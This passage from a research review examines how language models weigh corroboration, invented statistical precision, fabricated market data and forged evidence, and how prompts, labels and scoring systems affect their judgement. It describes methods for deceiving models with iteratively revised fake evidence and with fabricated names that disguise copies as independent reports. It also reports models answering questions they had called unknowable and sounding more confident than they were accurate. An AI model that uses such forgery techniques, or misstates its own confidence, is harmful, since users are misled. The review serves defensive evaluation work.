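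They tested both methods on real articles with false claims inserted, showing the model only one report from each group of suspected copies. Before this filtering, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. Afterwards, it accepted 9% of those spread by copies and 14% of those spread by rewrites, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

Adding made-up details to the rewrites weakened the defence, because the new details made a copy look like separate reporting. With these details, phi4 accepted 34% of the false claims. The test of names also recognised only 17% of the real articles that journalists had based on a shared source. A fabricated name can therefore make a claim seem better supported even if nobody finds the name convincing.

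### Reports that are partly independent

Two reports can share a source without being exact copies. If two newspapers base their stories on the same news agency report, their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than a second copy of one paper, because each newspaper might have caught a mistake. It is still weaker evidence than agreement between two reporters who investigated separately.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their test, each report about a yes-or-no question is right 65% of the time, and each source issues three reports. The more correlated the reports are, the more they tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide to a reader who began with even odds.

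| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability that the reports are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Counting each source only once is correct when its reports are exact copies, but otherwise it discards evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models the reliability and correlation of the reports, which readers of real documents rarely know, and compared the models' answers with the exact probabilities. When the correlation was zero, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without help. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse, because they followed the instruction almost perfectly and so discarded evidence.

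The same instruction made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, less accurate when the correlation was zero but more accurate when the reports were exact copies, probably because it had been counting the copies as extra evidence.

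## Whether invented precision sways language models

Invented detail can sway language models about as much as genuine detail, at least when it looks professional and has no obvious flaw. The effect varies greatly between models and kinds of detail. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change only the support offered for a claim.

### Relevance and style in 2024

Early evidence suggested that models paid little attention to signs of rigour. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on many pairs of passages, each pair containing one that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". They then measured how often a model's answer agreed with each passage.

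They then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references, extra information or a more objective tone either made no difference or made a passage slightly less convincing to the language models. Adding a first line that read "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, made a passage considerably more convincing. That line makes a passage look more relevant but gives no evidence that it is true.

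When a model rated how convincing a passage was without seeing any others, its rating did little to predict how often it chose that passage over a competing one.

These results don't rule out an effect of detail in other settings. The passages averaged about 365 words, and some already contained studies and figures, so one more reference may have added little. Detail could have a larger effect on a claim that starts with no support.

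### One analyst among four sources

Pradhan and Goley tested claims of that kind in June 2026. They placed each model in an invented workplace chat where four sources give conflicting figures and a colleague asks for the model's best estimate. In one version, the figure is the percentage of customers that a software company keeps, and the sources are a senior partner at an investment firm, a bank, an executive at a customer's company and the firm's own analyst. The other two versions are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

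The experiment presented the analyst's figure in six ways. In the customer version, they were as follows:

| Presentation | What the analyst offers in support of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A mention of "my churn model" |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales records covering 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same method, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
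| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same method, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a *p*-value of 0.0000001 |
| Misplaced jargon | Real statistical terms that don't suit the task, such as "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Misplaced jargon with a statistic | The same terms, with a measure of fit of 0.89 |

Pradhan and Goley measured how much a model relied on the analyst as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

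Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, and one that answers 75% scores 1. An answer of 66% scores 20/29, or about 0.69.

More than a million trials tested six models: three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. The trials also varied which sources agreed with the analyst and whether anyone disclosed a conflict of interest.

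### Why the interval is impossible

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a simple percentage, its width depends mainly on the size of the sample. If 75% of 2,400 accounts renewed, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so sampling error alone gives a width of about 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is only 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow.

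An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about 58² times as many accounts, or roughly eight million. It is a clear case of false precision. The valid interval of 72–78% is wider than 3.5 points, but that isn't suspicious, because uncertainty from sources other than sampling can widen an interval.

The flaws in the other two versions are harder to spot. The advertising analyst reports a *p*-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. One common test compares the actual result with those for every other way of dividing the regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 possible divisions in total, so the test's *p*-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't name the test, so a reader has to know how people usually analyse such experiments to spot the flaw.

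In the disease version, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between a forecast based partly on sewage samples and later clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75, although published correlations have reached about 0.87. A value of 0.97 is therefore very suspicious but, unlike the interval, not mathematically impossible.

### How far the models moved

When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, describing a sound method had the largest effect on the models' estimates. Adding valid statistics moved the estimates further towards the analyst's figure, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect as adding valid ones. Misplaced jargon had almost no effect.

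| Model | Reliance with valid statistics | Reliance with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The description of the method is also precise and uncheckable, like the count of 412 drums in the warehouse report. Giving it some weight is still reasonable because the other sources didn't explain their figures, but someone who did no analysis could write the same description.

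The impossible interval is harder to excuse. Pradhan and Goley argue that an analyst who reports one deserves no more trust than an analyst who leaves the statistics out. Arguably, the first analyst deserves less. Suppose 1 in 100 analysts who had done the work would misreport an interval this badly, compared with 5 in 100 who had made the work up. The likelihood ratio for real work would be 0.2, so the interval would be evidence that the analyst made the work up.

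The 74% figure is an average over three versions that differed widely. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' combined influence on the estimate. A share of 25% would mean that all four counted equally. The table shows the analyst's share for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over chats with different patterns of agreement.

| Version | Sound method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
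|---|---|---|---|
| Customers kept | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the customer version, the impossible interval did not increase the analyst's influence over Opus or Sonnet 4.5, and it raised the analyst's share for GPT-5.4 by only one percentage point. By Pradhan and Goley's standard, these three models handled the most obvious flaw acceptably. The interval increased the analyst's influence over the other three models, most of all OLMo 3.1, where the analyst's share rose from 35% to 51%.

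Flaws that take specialist knowledge to notice misled the models much more easily. The impossible statistics in the advertising and disease versions persuaded Opus slightly more than the valid ones did. This makes sense if Opus missed the flaw, because a smaller *p*-value or higher correlation normally means stronger evidence.

The models might have moved towards the analyst's figure just because it was a salient number. To test this, Pradhan and Goley asked them which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Across the three versions, the models chose the analyst 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst gave a bare claim, and 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave a sound method with impossible statistics.

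Opus again did better with the interval. In the customer version, it chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only the method, but 52% of the time when it also included the impossible interval. Asking directly about credibility seems to have made the flaw matter more than asking for a number did.

Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the reliance score by an average of only 0.018, while giving the analyst a sound method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445. The disclosures were fairly subtle, however. In one, the analyst mentions having used the same model "when I sourced them", and the reader has to infer that the analyst has a stake in the company's success.

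### Recognising a flaw without using it

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the statistics as an expert would. They counted how often it identified the specific flaw.

| Flaw | Five models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval too narrow | 95–100% | 100% |
| Correlation too high | 75–97% | 20% |
| *p*-value too low | 0–15% | 23% |

Most models could therefore recognise two of the three flaws. The advertising result has a simpler explanation, since a model that can't find a flaw when asked to look for one is unlikely to notice it in a busy conversation. The gap between being able to recognise a flaw and using that ability is clearest in the disease version. When asked to review the message, Opus identified the excessive correlation 96% of the time, yet it gave the analyst more influence when the message included that correlation.

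The review makes the models look better at telling good statistics from bad than they are. All six criticised every valid message too, so their criticism alone would not have helped a user decide which messages to trust. The review also used a single message and asked for faults, while the chat had four sources and asked for an estimate, and either difference could explain why the models overlooked the flaws in the chat. When instructions to check the statistics were added to the chat, some models doubted the impossible figures, but they doubted valid ones too.

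Five of the models produced written reasoning that Pradhan and Goley could examine. This reasoning included doubts about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials in the customer version, and about the flawed statistic in at most 6% of trials in the other two versions. Even when their reasoning included such doubts, the models often relied on the analyst. In the customer trials with doubts about the interval, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 48%.

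In one trial, the analyst gave a figure of 49% with an interval of 48.97–49.03%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" and wrote, "Something seems off." It then gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52–55%.

Sonnet's answer is more reasonable than it first appears, because an analyst can calculate an average correctly but get the interval wrong, and none of the other sources had described a method. But a reader who suspects an error should usually move back towards the other sources or ask the analyst to explain, and Sonnet's answer was only a few points from the analyst's figure.

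Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. The overall pattern was the same when Pradhan and Goley turned reasoning off in the four models that allowed it. They also tested OLMo at several stages of its training. In later stages, it got better at telling sound methods from misplaced jargon, and the difference in its reliance on the two grew from 0.44 to 0.61. But the difference in its reliance on valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

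### Evidence from inside two models

To look for a cause, Pradhan and Goley examined the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a property of the text from these numbers. Each probe was trained on one version of the chat and tested on another, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect detection.

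A probe for telling sound methods from misplaced jargon scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but a probe for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models saw only the analyst's message, the statistics probe averaged 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the other sources in the chat suppress the models' internal signal that a statistic is invalid.

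This conclusion may be too strong. The averages for messages shown alone include, as successes, probes that separated the two groups but labelled them the wrong way round. For example, a probe trained on the disease version ranked every impossible interval as more valid than every valid one, yet got a perfect score. The two kinds of flaw evidently left different traces, so there may never have been a general signal of invalidity to suppress.

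Some information about the flaw also survives in the chat. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the customer version distinguished the two kinds of message almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. The probe may have detected only the added *p*-value, which the valid message lacks, but the result shows that a failure to generalise across topics doesn't prove the information is absent.

In another test, Pradhan and Goley measured which parts of the message affected the estimate. They added random noise to a model's representation of the analyst's supporting text, then restored the original representation one layer at a time to see how much of the original estimate came back. In Qwen, the results for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical. The supporting text strongly affected the estimate when the analyst stood alone, but hardly at all when most sources agreed with the analyst.

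These tests fit the behaviour well, since they suggest the models respond to the description of a method without checking its numbers. But they cover only two models, and the most detailed tests used Qwen, which relied on the analyst least. The noise test also made the models answer immediately, so it can't show what happens during long reasoning. Pradhan and Goley had no access to the activations of Claude or GPT-5.4.

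### Invented market data

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied invented data with no visible flaw, unlike the impossible interval, whose flaw a careful reader can find. Twelve models played an analyst whose client asks about something unpredictable, such as whether the price of bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know.

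Short-term price movements are close to a coin toss, and a search can't reveal them in advance. Aggarwal therefore treated declining to answer as the correct response and any answer as a "commitment". The table shows how often the models committed on the same 24 events when the prompt included different panels of market data.

| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Thin panel of real prices and two technical indicators | 24.5% |
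| Full panel with six indicators, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel with real prices and invented indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every figure invented | 36.8% |

The invented figures were values for the same asset from a different date, which Aggarwal adjusted to be consistent with one another. Compared with the thin panel, the wholly invented panel raised commitment by about 12 percentage points and the real panel by about 13. The difference between the invented and real panels could easily be due to chance.

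The models' mistake was to treat either panel as a reason to answer. The real indicators were no more useful than the invented ones for predicting the future price, so the models should have ignored both. Failing to detect the invented indicators was not a mistake, because nothing in the panel showed that they were invented.

The averages conceal enormous differences between models:

| Model | Thin panel | Full real panel | Full panel, invented indicators |
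|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus and two Grok models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three Claude models account for about three quarters of the average increase from the thin panel to the full real one. They committed on 40.3% of both the full real panels and the wholly invented ones. GPT-5.4 almost always answered, so the panel made little difference to it. Qwen3.7-plus looks cautious partly because three quarters of its replies were unreadable, and Aggarwal counted those as non-commitments.

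A model that resists invented precision on one set of questions may not resist it on another. In a separate test on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku 4.5 never committed when given a data panel, while Opus 4.8 committed 86.1% of the time. That is the reverse of their order in the table.

Aggarwal asked seven models about 16 cryptocurrency events, varying the number of indicators provided. The models committed to an answer 0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. They seem to have responded to the amount of professional-looking data as well as to its presence.

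### Stating a probability and acting on it

Aggarwal found that data had a much larger effect on whether a model answered than on the probability it gave. Across 40 stock-market cases, models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time with no data and 54.0% of the time with a full panel. The average gap between their stated probabilities and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Most of the committed answers were therefore close to 50%. If Aggarwal had counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with a full panel would have been 7.5%. This makes the headline figure less alarming, since a client who hears "53%" learns that the analyst is very unsure. But the client still receives a forecast when the model could have explained that no useful forecast was possible.

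The forecasts were also slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time. Aggarwal scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, so lower scores are better. The models scored 0.281, while always answering 50% scores 0.250. The models tended to expect recent price trends to continue, and in this sample the trends often reversed. Because the models usually agreed with one another, their 257 forecasts provide much less evidence than 257 independent forecasts would, and the models might have looked skilful in a different period.

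A model can evidently have a reasonable view of the uncertainty and still act as if it didn't. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether a question was knowable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time with a full panel. Across prompts with and without data, they answered only 0.4% of the questions they had called unknowable. They could also read the panels accurately. On questions the data settled, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they answered almost every time and made one error in 859 answers.

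One possible explanation is that the model infers from a page of indicators that the client expects an analysis, whereas it could answer a bare question about next month's price by saying that nobody knows. The model could then give a forecast even if the data hadn't raised its estimate of how predictable the price is. Aggarwal's results are consistent with this, but the experiment didn't test what the models inferred about the client's wishes.

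Tests that measure only stated probabilities can therefore miss part of the effect of invented detail. If a model gave the fire in the warehouse report a 55% probability with or without the exact alarm time, the detail would seem harmless. But it would matter a great deal if it also led the model to send an evacuation notice. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions, and the results depended heavily on the prompt's format.

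### Evidence written to resist refutation

Invented evidence becomes much more persuasive when the parts a model can recognise as false are removed. In *The Facade of Truth*, Herun Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims and write evidence for them, such as fake expert statements and leaked reports. (Alexander Wan, who led the 2024 study, is a different researcher.) Another copy of GPT-4.1 then checked the evidence for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove them.

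Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table shows average ratings for the subtlest false claims.

| Evidence shown with the claim | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| First draft | 1.72 | 1.79 | 2.15 |
| After one round of revision | 3.57 | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| After three rounds | 3.91 | 3.39 | 4.05 |

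The first drafts had little effect, though they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. A single round of revision moved all three models from disbelief to the upper half of the scale. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0% in belief ratings across the models they tested. For GPT-5, the change was about two points out of a possible four, which is smaller than the percentage makes it sound.

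The revisions also changed the models' advice. GPT-5 answered 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the false evidence. The evidence changed 29% of its recommendations, and often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice.

Qwen-turbo was more vulnerable with reasoning turned on. It gave the subtlest claims an average rating of 4.05 after three rounds of revision, compared with 3.36 with reasoning turned off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to build a coherent account from the material they are given. This is plausible, but a result from one model doesn't establish a general rule.

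The experiment reports no ratings for true claims with genuine evidence. If those ratings were close to 5, the models would still have been distinguishing true claims from false ones to some extent. It also isn't obvious that the models should have rejected the revised evidence, since human experts judged 89.5% of it credible. A reader who receives several credible reports and can't check any of them has some reason to believe the claim a little more.

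### Detailed and general evidence

None of these experiments isolates the effect of making the same evidence more specific. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) came closer in *From Evidence to Belief* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with either highly detailed or general evidence. Both kinds contained the right answer, so an ideal reader would have answered correctly with either.

The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was detailed, but their answers were no more accurate. When they had to state their confidence, both models were more accurate with the general evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made the answer harder to find. A user who relied on the stated confidence would have trusted the models more with the detailed evidence, where they made more mistakes.

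The result also depended on how Kim and colleagues measured confidence. They asked the models how confident they were and also looked at the probability each model assigned to the words of its answer. That probability did not reliably rise with more detailed evidence, so detail may have affected how confident the models sounded more than how firmly they held to an answer.

In another test, Kim and colleagues gave the models evidence that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose from 67% with no evidence to 85% with this weak evidence, while its stated confidence stayed at about 84–85%. Detailed evidence had the opposite effect, raising the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

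### Why the results differ

The 2024 finding that references and style hardly matter seems to conflict with the large effect of the analyst's method. The two results come from different models and different comparisons. Adding a reference to a long web page changes the page only slightly, while adding a sound method to a bare claim explains how the source knows it, which is often useful evidence. Nobody in these studies ran the older models on the chat or the newer ones on the web pages, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

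Relevance still mattered in the later experiments. When Aggarwal gave models a full panel of data about the wrong asset, commitment fell to 3.5%, compared with 54.0% when the data covered the right one. The models in the chat also gave little weight to statistical terms that didn't suit the task. In both cases, the models discounted supporting material that didn't fit the question, though they often failed to detect inconsistencies among its numbers.

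The first drafts in *The Facade of Truth* failed to persuade models, but impossible statistics often succeeded. A likely reason is that the statistics take more work to check. A model may immediately recognise a conflict with a well-known fact, but an interval looks wrong only after a calculation or a comparison with the sample size. A forger may therefore deceive a model more easily with a false number that requires arithmetic to expose than with a false statement about a famous person.

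It is still uncertain how much the exact minute in the warehouse report would sway a model, because the chat experiment added whole descriptions of a method and Aggarwal added panels of data. A direct test would give models two reports that differ only in the time of the alarm, written as 03:17 in one and about a quarter past three in the other. It would need to measure what the models believed and what they did next.

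Of the five studies, Aggarwal's tested the newest models, but none tested a model released in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Sol consistently used observers' records, which suggests improvement on a related task. However, the prompts stated those records openly, whereas a model has to check the analyst's interval to notice that it is impossible. To distinguish better judgement from blanket scepticism, a rerun of the chat with current models would need to include both valid and impossible statistics, as the original did.

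## Instructions and credibility labels given at reading time

A developer can try to improve a model's judgement without changing its weights by adding instructions to the prompt or attaching a credibility score to each document. This costs less than fine-tuning and works with models whose weights are private. Results so far are mixed. Telling models to check statistics often made them doubt sound figures as well as impossible ones, but giving two models a rule about weighing sources made them rely much more on the sources' records.

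### What a remedy should achieve

A reader may or may not trust sound evidence, and may or may not trust unsound evidence, which gives four combinations.

| | Trusts sound evidence | Doesn't trust sound evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts unsound evidence | Credulity | Judgement that is backwards |
| Doesn't trust unsound evidence | Selective discernment | Blanket scepticism |

The aim is for models to doubt unreliable evidence while still trusting sound evidence. A test has to measure trust in sound evidence to distinguish this from blanket scepticism, and the experiment with invented clinical details didn't do so. Because trust is a matter of degree, researchers usually measure how much a remedy changes trust in each kind of evidence.

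### Three prompts about statistics

Pradhan and Goley tested three additions to the prompt in their workplace chat, using cases where an analyst disagreed with all three other sources:

- a general call to think carefully and evaluate every source critically
- a request to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and to flag any source whose "numbers don't add up"
- a checklist with three questions: whether the reported precision fits the sample size, whether any correlation exceeds the known limit for such data, and whether the method suits the study

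The checklist also instructed the model to give less weight to any source that failed a check. It covered the exact kinds of flaw that appeared in the experiment, which a developer wouldn't normally know in advance. Pradhan and Goley included it to find out the most a prompt could achieve.

The table shows how each addition changed the models' reliance on the analyst, on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the analyst's figure). The first number in each cell is the change for impossible statistics, and the second is the change for valid ones.

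| Model | Call for care | Request to check | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.01 / +0.03 | −0.24 / −0.05 | −0.39 / −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.03 / +0.08 | −0.15 / −0.17 | −0.45 / −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.01 / +0.04 | −0.04 / −0.03 | −0.01 / +0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 / +0.07 | −0.19 / −0.15 | −0.22 / −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 | +0.08 / +0.11 | −0.19 / −0.16 | +0.05 / +0.10 |
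| Qwen3 32B | −0.02 / −0.02 | −0.04 / −0.04 | +0.12 / +0.24 |

No model learned to distrust only the impossible statistics. Whenever a prompt substantially lowered a model's trust in them, it also lowered trust in valid ones. The checklist made OLMo and Qwen trust the impossible statistics more. Haiku came close to the right pattern, but its 0.01 drop in trust is negligible.

The checklist improved the models' ability to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. Before the checklist, they relied on valid statistics only about 0.04 more than on impossible ones, on average. With it, the gap was about 0.18, and it grew in all six models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the goal, as its reliance on the impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and its reliance on the valid ones by only 0.04. In three models, however, the checklist also reduced trust in the honest analyst. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the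 prompts produced blanket scepticism, which describes Sonnet's response to the request to check very well but is too harsh on the checklist.

Models may reject some valid analyses because they apply the checklist too literally. The valid interval in the customer version, 72–78%, is wider than the formula for a simple percentage gives, so a strict reader could decide that it doesn't fit the sample size. In the disease version, the valid correlation is 0.71, and Pradhan and Goley's estimates of the limit range from about 0.62 to 0.75. A model that used the lower figure would reject an honest analyst's result.

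The averages also include the advertising version, where a prompt was unlikely to help because most of the models couldn't find the flaw even in isolation.

### Restating the evidence and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues had better results with instructions about sources. In their main experiment, many models could identify which of two observers had the better record but didn't use that knowledge when choosing between the observers' claims. They then took three Qwen models and added one of four texts just before the final question:

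- irrelevant text of about the same length as the structured record below
- a paragraph restating the relevant facts, such as each observer's record and when the events occurred
- the same facts as a structured record, organised by source and by how the reports were related
- the structured record followed by a rule for weighing evidence

The rule required the model to consider each source's record, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent, and when the events happened. It also barred the model from counting repeated reports as separate confirmation or favouring a claim because of its position in the text. The rule was identical in every scenario and didn't favour either answer.

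The table shows how far the models' choices changed, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped the two observers' records.

| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

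Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and adding the rule helped much more, by 39.2 and 47.2 points over the structured record alone. Organising the facts made little difference once they were in the prompt. The improvement held in the 80 scenarios with the most natural wording, where the effect with the rule was 63.7 points in one model and 61.3 in the other.

These prompts never got the smaller model to use the records, although the rule did make it respond more strongly to independent evidence. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen3.8-27B still ignored the exact number of correct reports for each observer when Zhang and colleagues added it in a separate test. A developer therefore has to test a rule on the model that will use it.

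The additions also had a side effect. When the same person repeated a claim, Qwen3.5-27B moved away from it by 26.2 points with the facts restated, and still by 17.2 points with the rule. GPT-6 Sol made the same mistake in the main experiment.

The experiment doesn't test for one of the errors in the two-by-two table, because the models had to choose between two claims and couldn't reject both. Even a model that had become more suspicious of every source would have had to pick one. The result shows that the rule moved trust towards the source with the better record, but it doesn't show whether the rule would have made the models too cautious if they could have declined to answer.

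### Why a rule about sources may be easier to follow

The prompt already contained everything needed to apply the rule to an observer's record. The two larger models could already identify the observer with the better record about 99% of the time. The rule mainly gave them a reason to use that comparison.

Checking a statistic takes more steps. To reject the analyst's interval, a model has to notice the sample size, recall or estimate how wide the interval should be, compare that with the reported width, and decide how much the mismatch matters. Checking the correlation in the disease version also requires a fact about sewage data that nobody in the chat mentions. Telling a model to check numbers doesn't supply missing knowledge, and a model that can't complete the check may give every number a little less weight.

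The two sets of experiments used different models and measured different things, so this explanation is tentative. A direct test would give the same model both tasks. The prompt could also include the result of the calculation, for example that a sample of 2,400 accounts should give an interval about 3.5 points wide. If the model then discounted only the impossible interval, the calculation would probably have been the obstacle.

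The structured record would also be harder to produce for real documents. Zhang and colleagues generated it from the known facts of their invented scenarios. For a real document, somebody would have to find out how often each source had been right and which reports shared an origin. The warehouse report arrived with no sender, so its record would contain little.

### Reliability labels

When a full record isn't available, a developer could attach a simple label, such as "this source is right 90% of the time". Models differ greatly in how they respond to such labels. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often four models adopted a source's wrong answer when the source's stated reliability was varied.

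| Model family | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The label affected Gemma a lot, Claude somewhat, and GPT and Qwen hardly at all. Gemma's 58.6% may be reasonable, since a source that is right nine times out of ten deserves a lot of weight. Qwen's results are harder to defend, because it followed a source labelled 20% reliable about as often as one labelled 90%.

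Some models move towards a source even when its label gives them no reason to. For *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. The prompt explained that when the source was wrong, it picked one of the three wrong options at random. If the source is right with probability *r*, its prediction is

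*r* / ((1 − *r*)/3)

times as likely if the option it names is correct as if some other given option is. At 25%, the ratio is 1 and the prediction is worthless. At 0%, the ratio is 0, so the model should rule that option out. Both models still moved substantially towards the source's answer at 25% and even at 0%, and a label of 1% moved them further than a label of 5%. Perhaps the mere mention of an answer makes a model more likely to give it.

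Telling a model that someone has already vetted a claim doesn't seem to help. Ashkinaze and colleagues considered whether models had ignored the reliability of news sites because the prompt only reported what a site had said, much like hearsay. They repeated the test with two models, describing the claims as verified or retrieved. Neither description made the models more responsive to the sites' reliability.

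A single label per source, like a single letter in the Admiralty Code, also can't reflect that a source may know one subject better than another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem that gives fictional informants a record of accuracy and varies the subject of their next claim.

### Scoring single claims

Another approach is to have separate software score the evidence before the answering model sees it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score individual claims, since one false sentence can sit in an otherwise accurate document. Their system works in four stages:

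1. A language model splits each document into short claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Orvale Storage – has a warehouse at – 18 Tannery Road".
2. Another model judges whether the subject and object are real and whether the relation between them holds, then gives the claim a credibility score from 0 to 10.
3. The system combines this score with the claim's relevance to the question and keeps the best claims.
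4. A model links these claims into chains of reasoning, which the answering model uses.

The second stage can catch a false relation between real things. In Jiang and colleagues' example, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but Einstein wasn't its first recipient.

They tested the system on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, after adding a false document to each set of passages. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on one dataset, HotPotQA, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model. In the "ideal" setting, the credibility scores evidently match which documents are false. In the other setting, a model generates the scores.

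| Method | Ideal scores | Generated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility labels in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Leaving out low-scoring documents | – | 38.6% |
| ReliableRAG, better of two versions | 55.1% | 40.3% |

With no protection, the model answered only 19.3% of questions correctly, down from 49.9% before the false documents were added. Any of these methods is therefore much better than nothing. But when a model generated the scores, ReliableRAG beat simple labels by only 1.8 points on this dataset, and by 6.5 and 4.2 points on the other two.

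At least on HotPotQA, the accuracy of the credibility scores mattered more than how the system used them. ReliableRAG lost nearly 15 points when it used generated scores instead of ideal ones. Its result with ideal scores also exceeds what the model achieved with no false documents, so part of the gain comes from better reasoning across documents rather than from credibility.

### Scoring documents by agreement

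*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility from the similarity between documents, without asking a model whether anything is true. The method assumes that credible documents tend to resemble the others a search returns. Software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then measures the distances between embeddings.

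The method imagines a perfectly true document that nobody has seen. It assumes that the squared distance between two real documents is the sum of their squared distances from the true one, on average. With three documents, the first one's squared distance from the truth is then

(*d*₁₂ + *d*₁₃ − *d*₂₃) / 2,

where *d*₁₂ is the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, and so on. The credibility score is 1 divided by this result. Suppose *d*₁₂ is 2 and the other two are 5. Documents 1 and 2 are then each 1 from the truth and document 3 is 4 from it, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25.

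CrEst can add the scores to the prompt as labels such as "low" and "high", or use them to adjust how much weight the answering model gives each document's words. Adila and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 26.86%, but the results varied. With labels, Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of common search questions rose from 59.7% to 64.3%. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on one dataset but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another.

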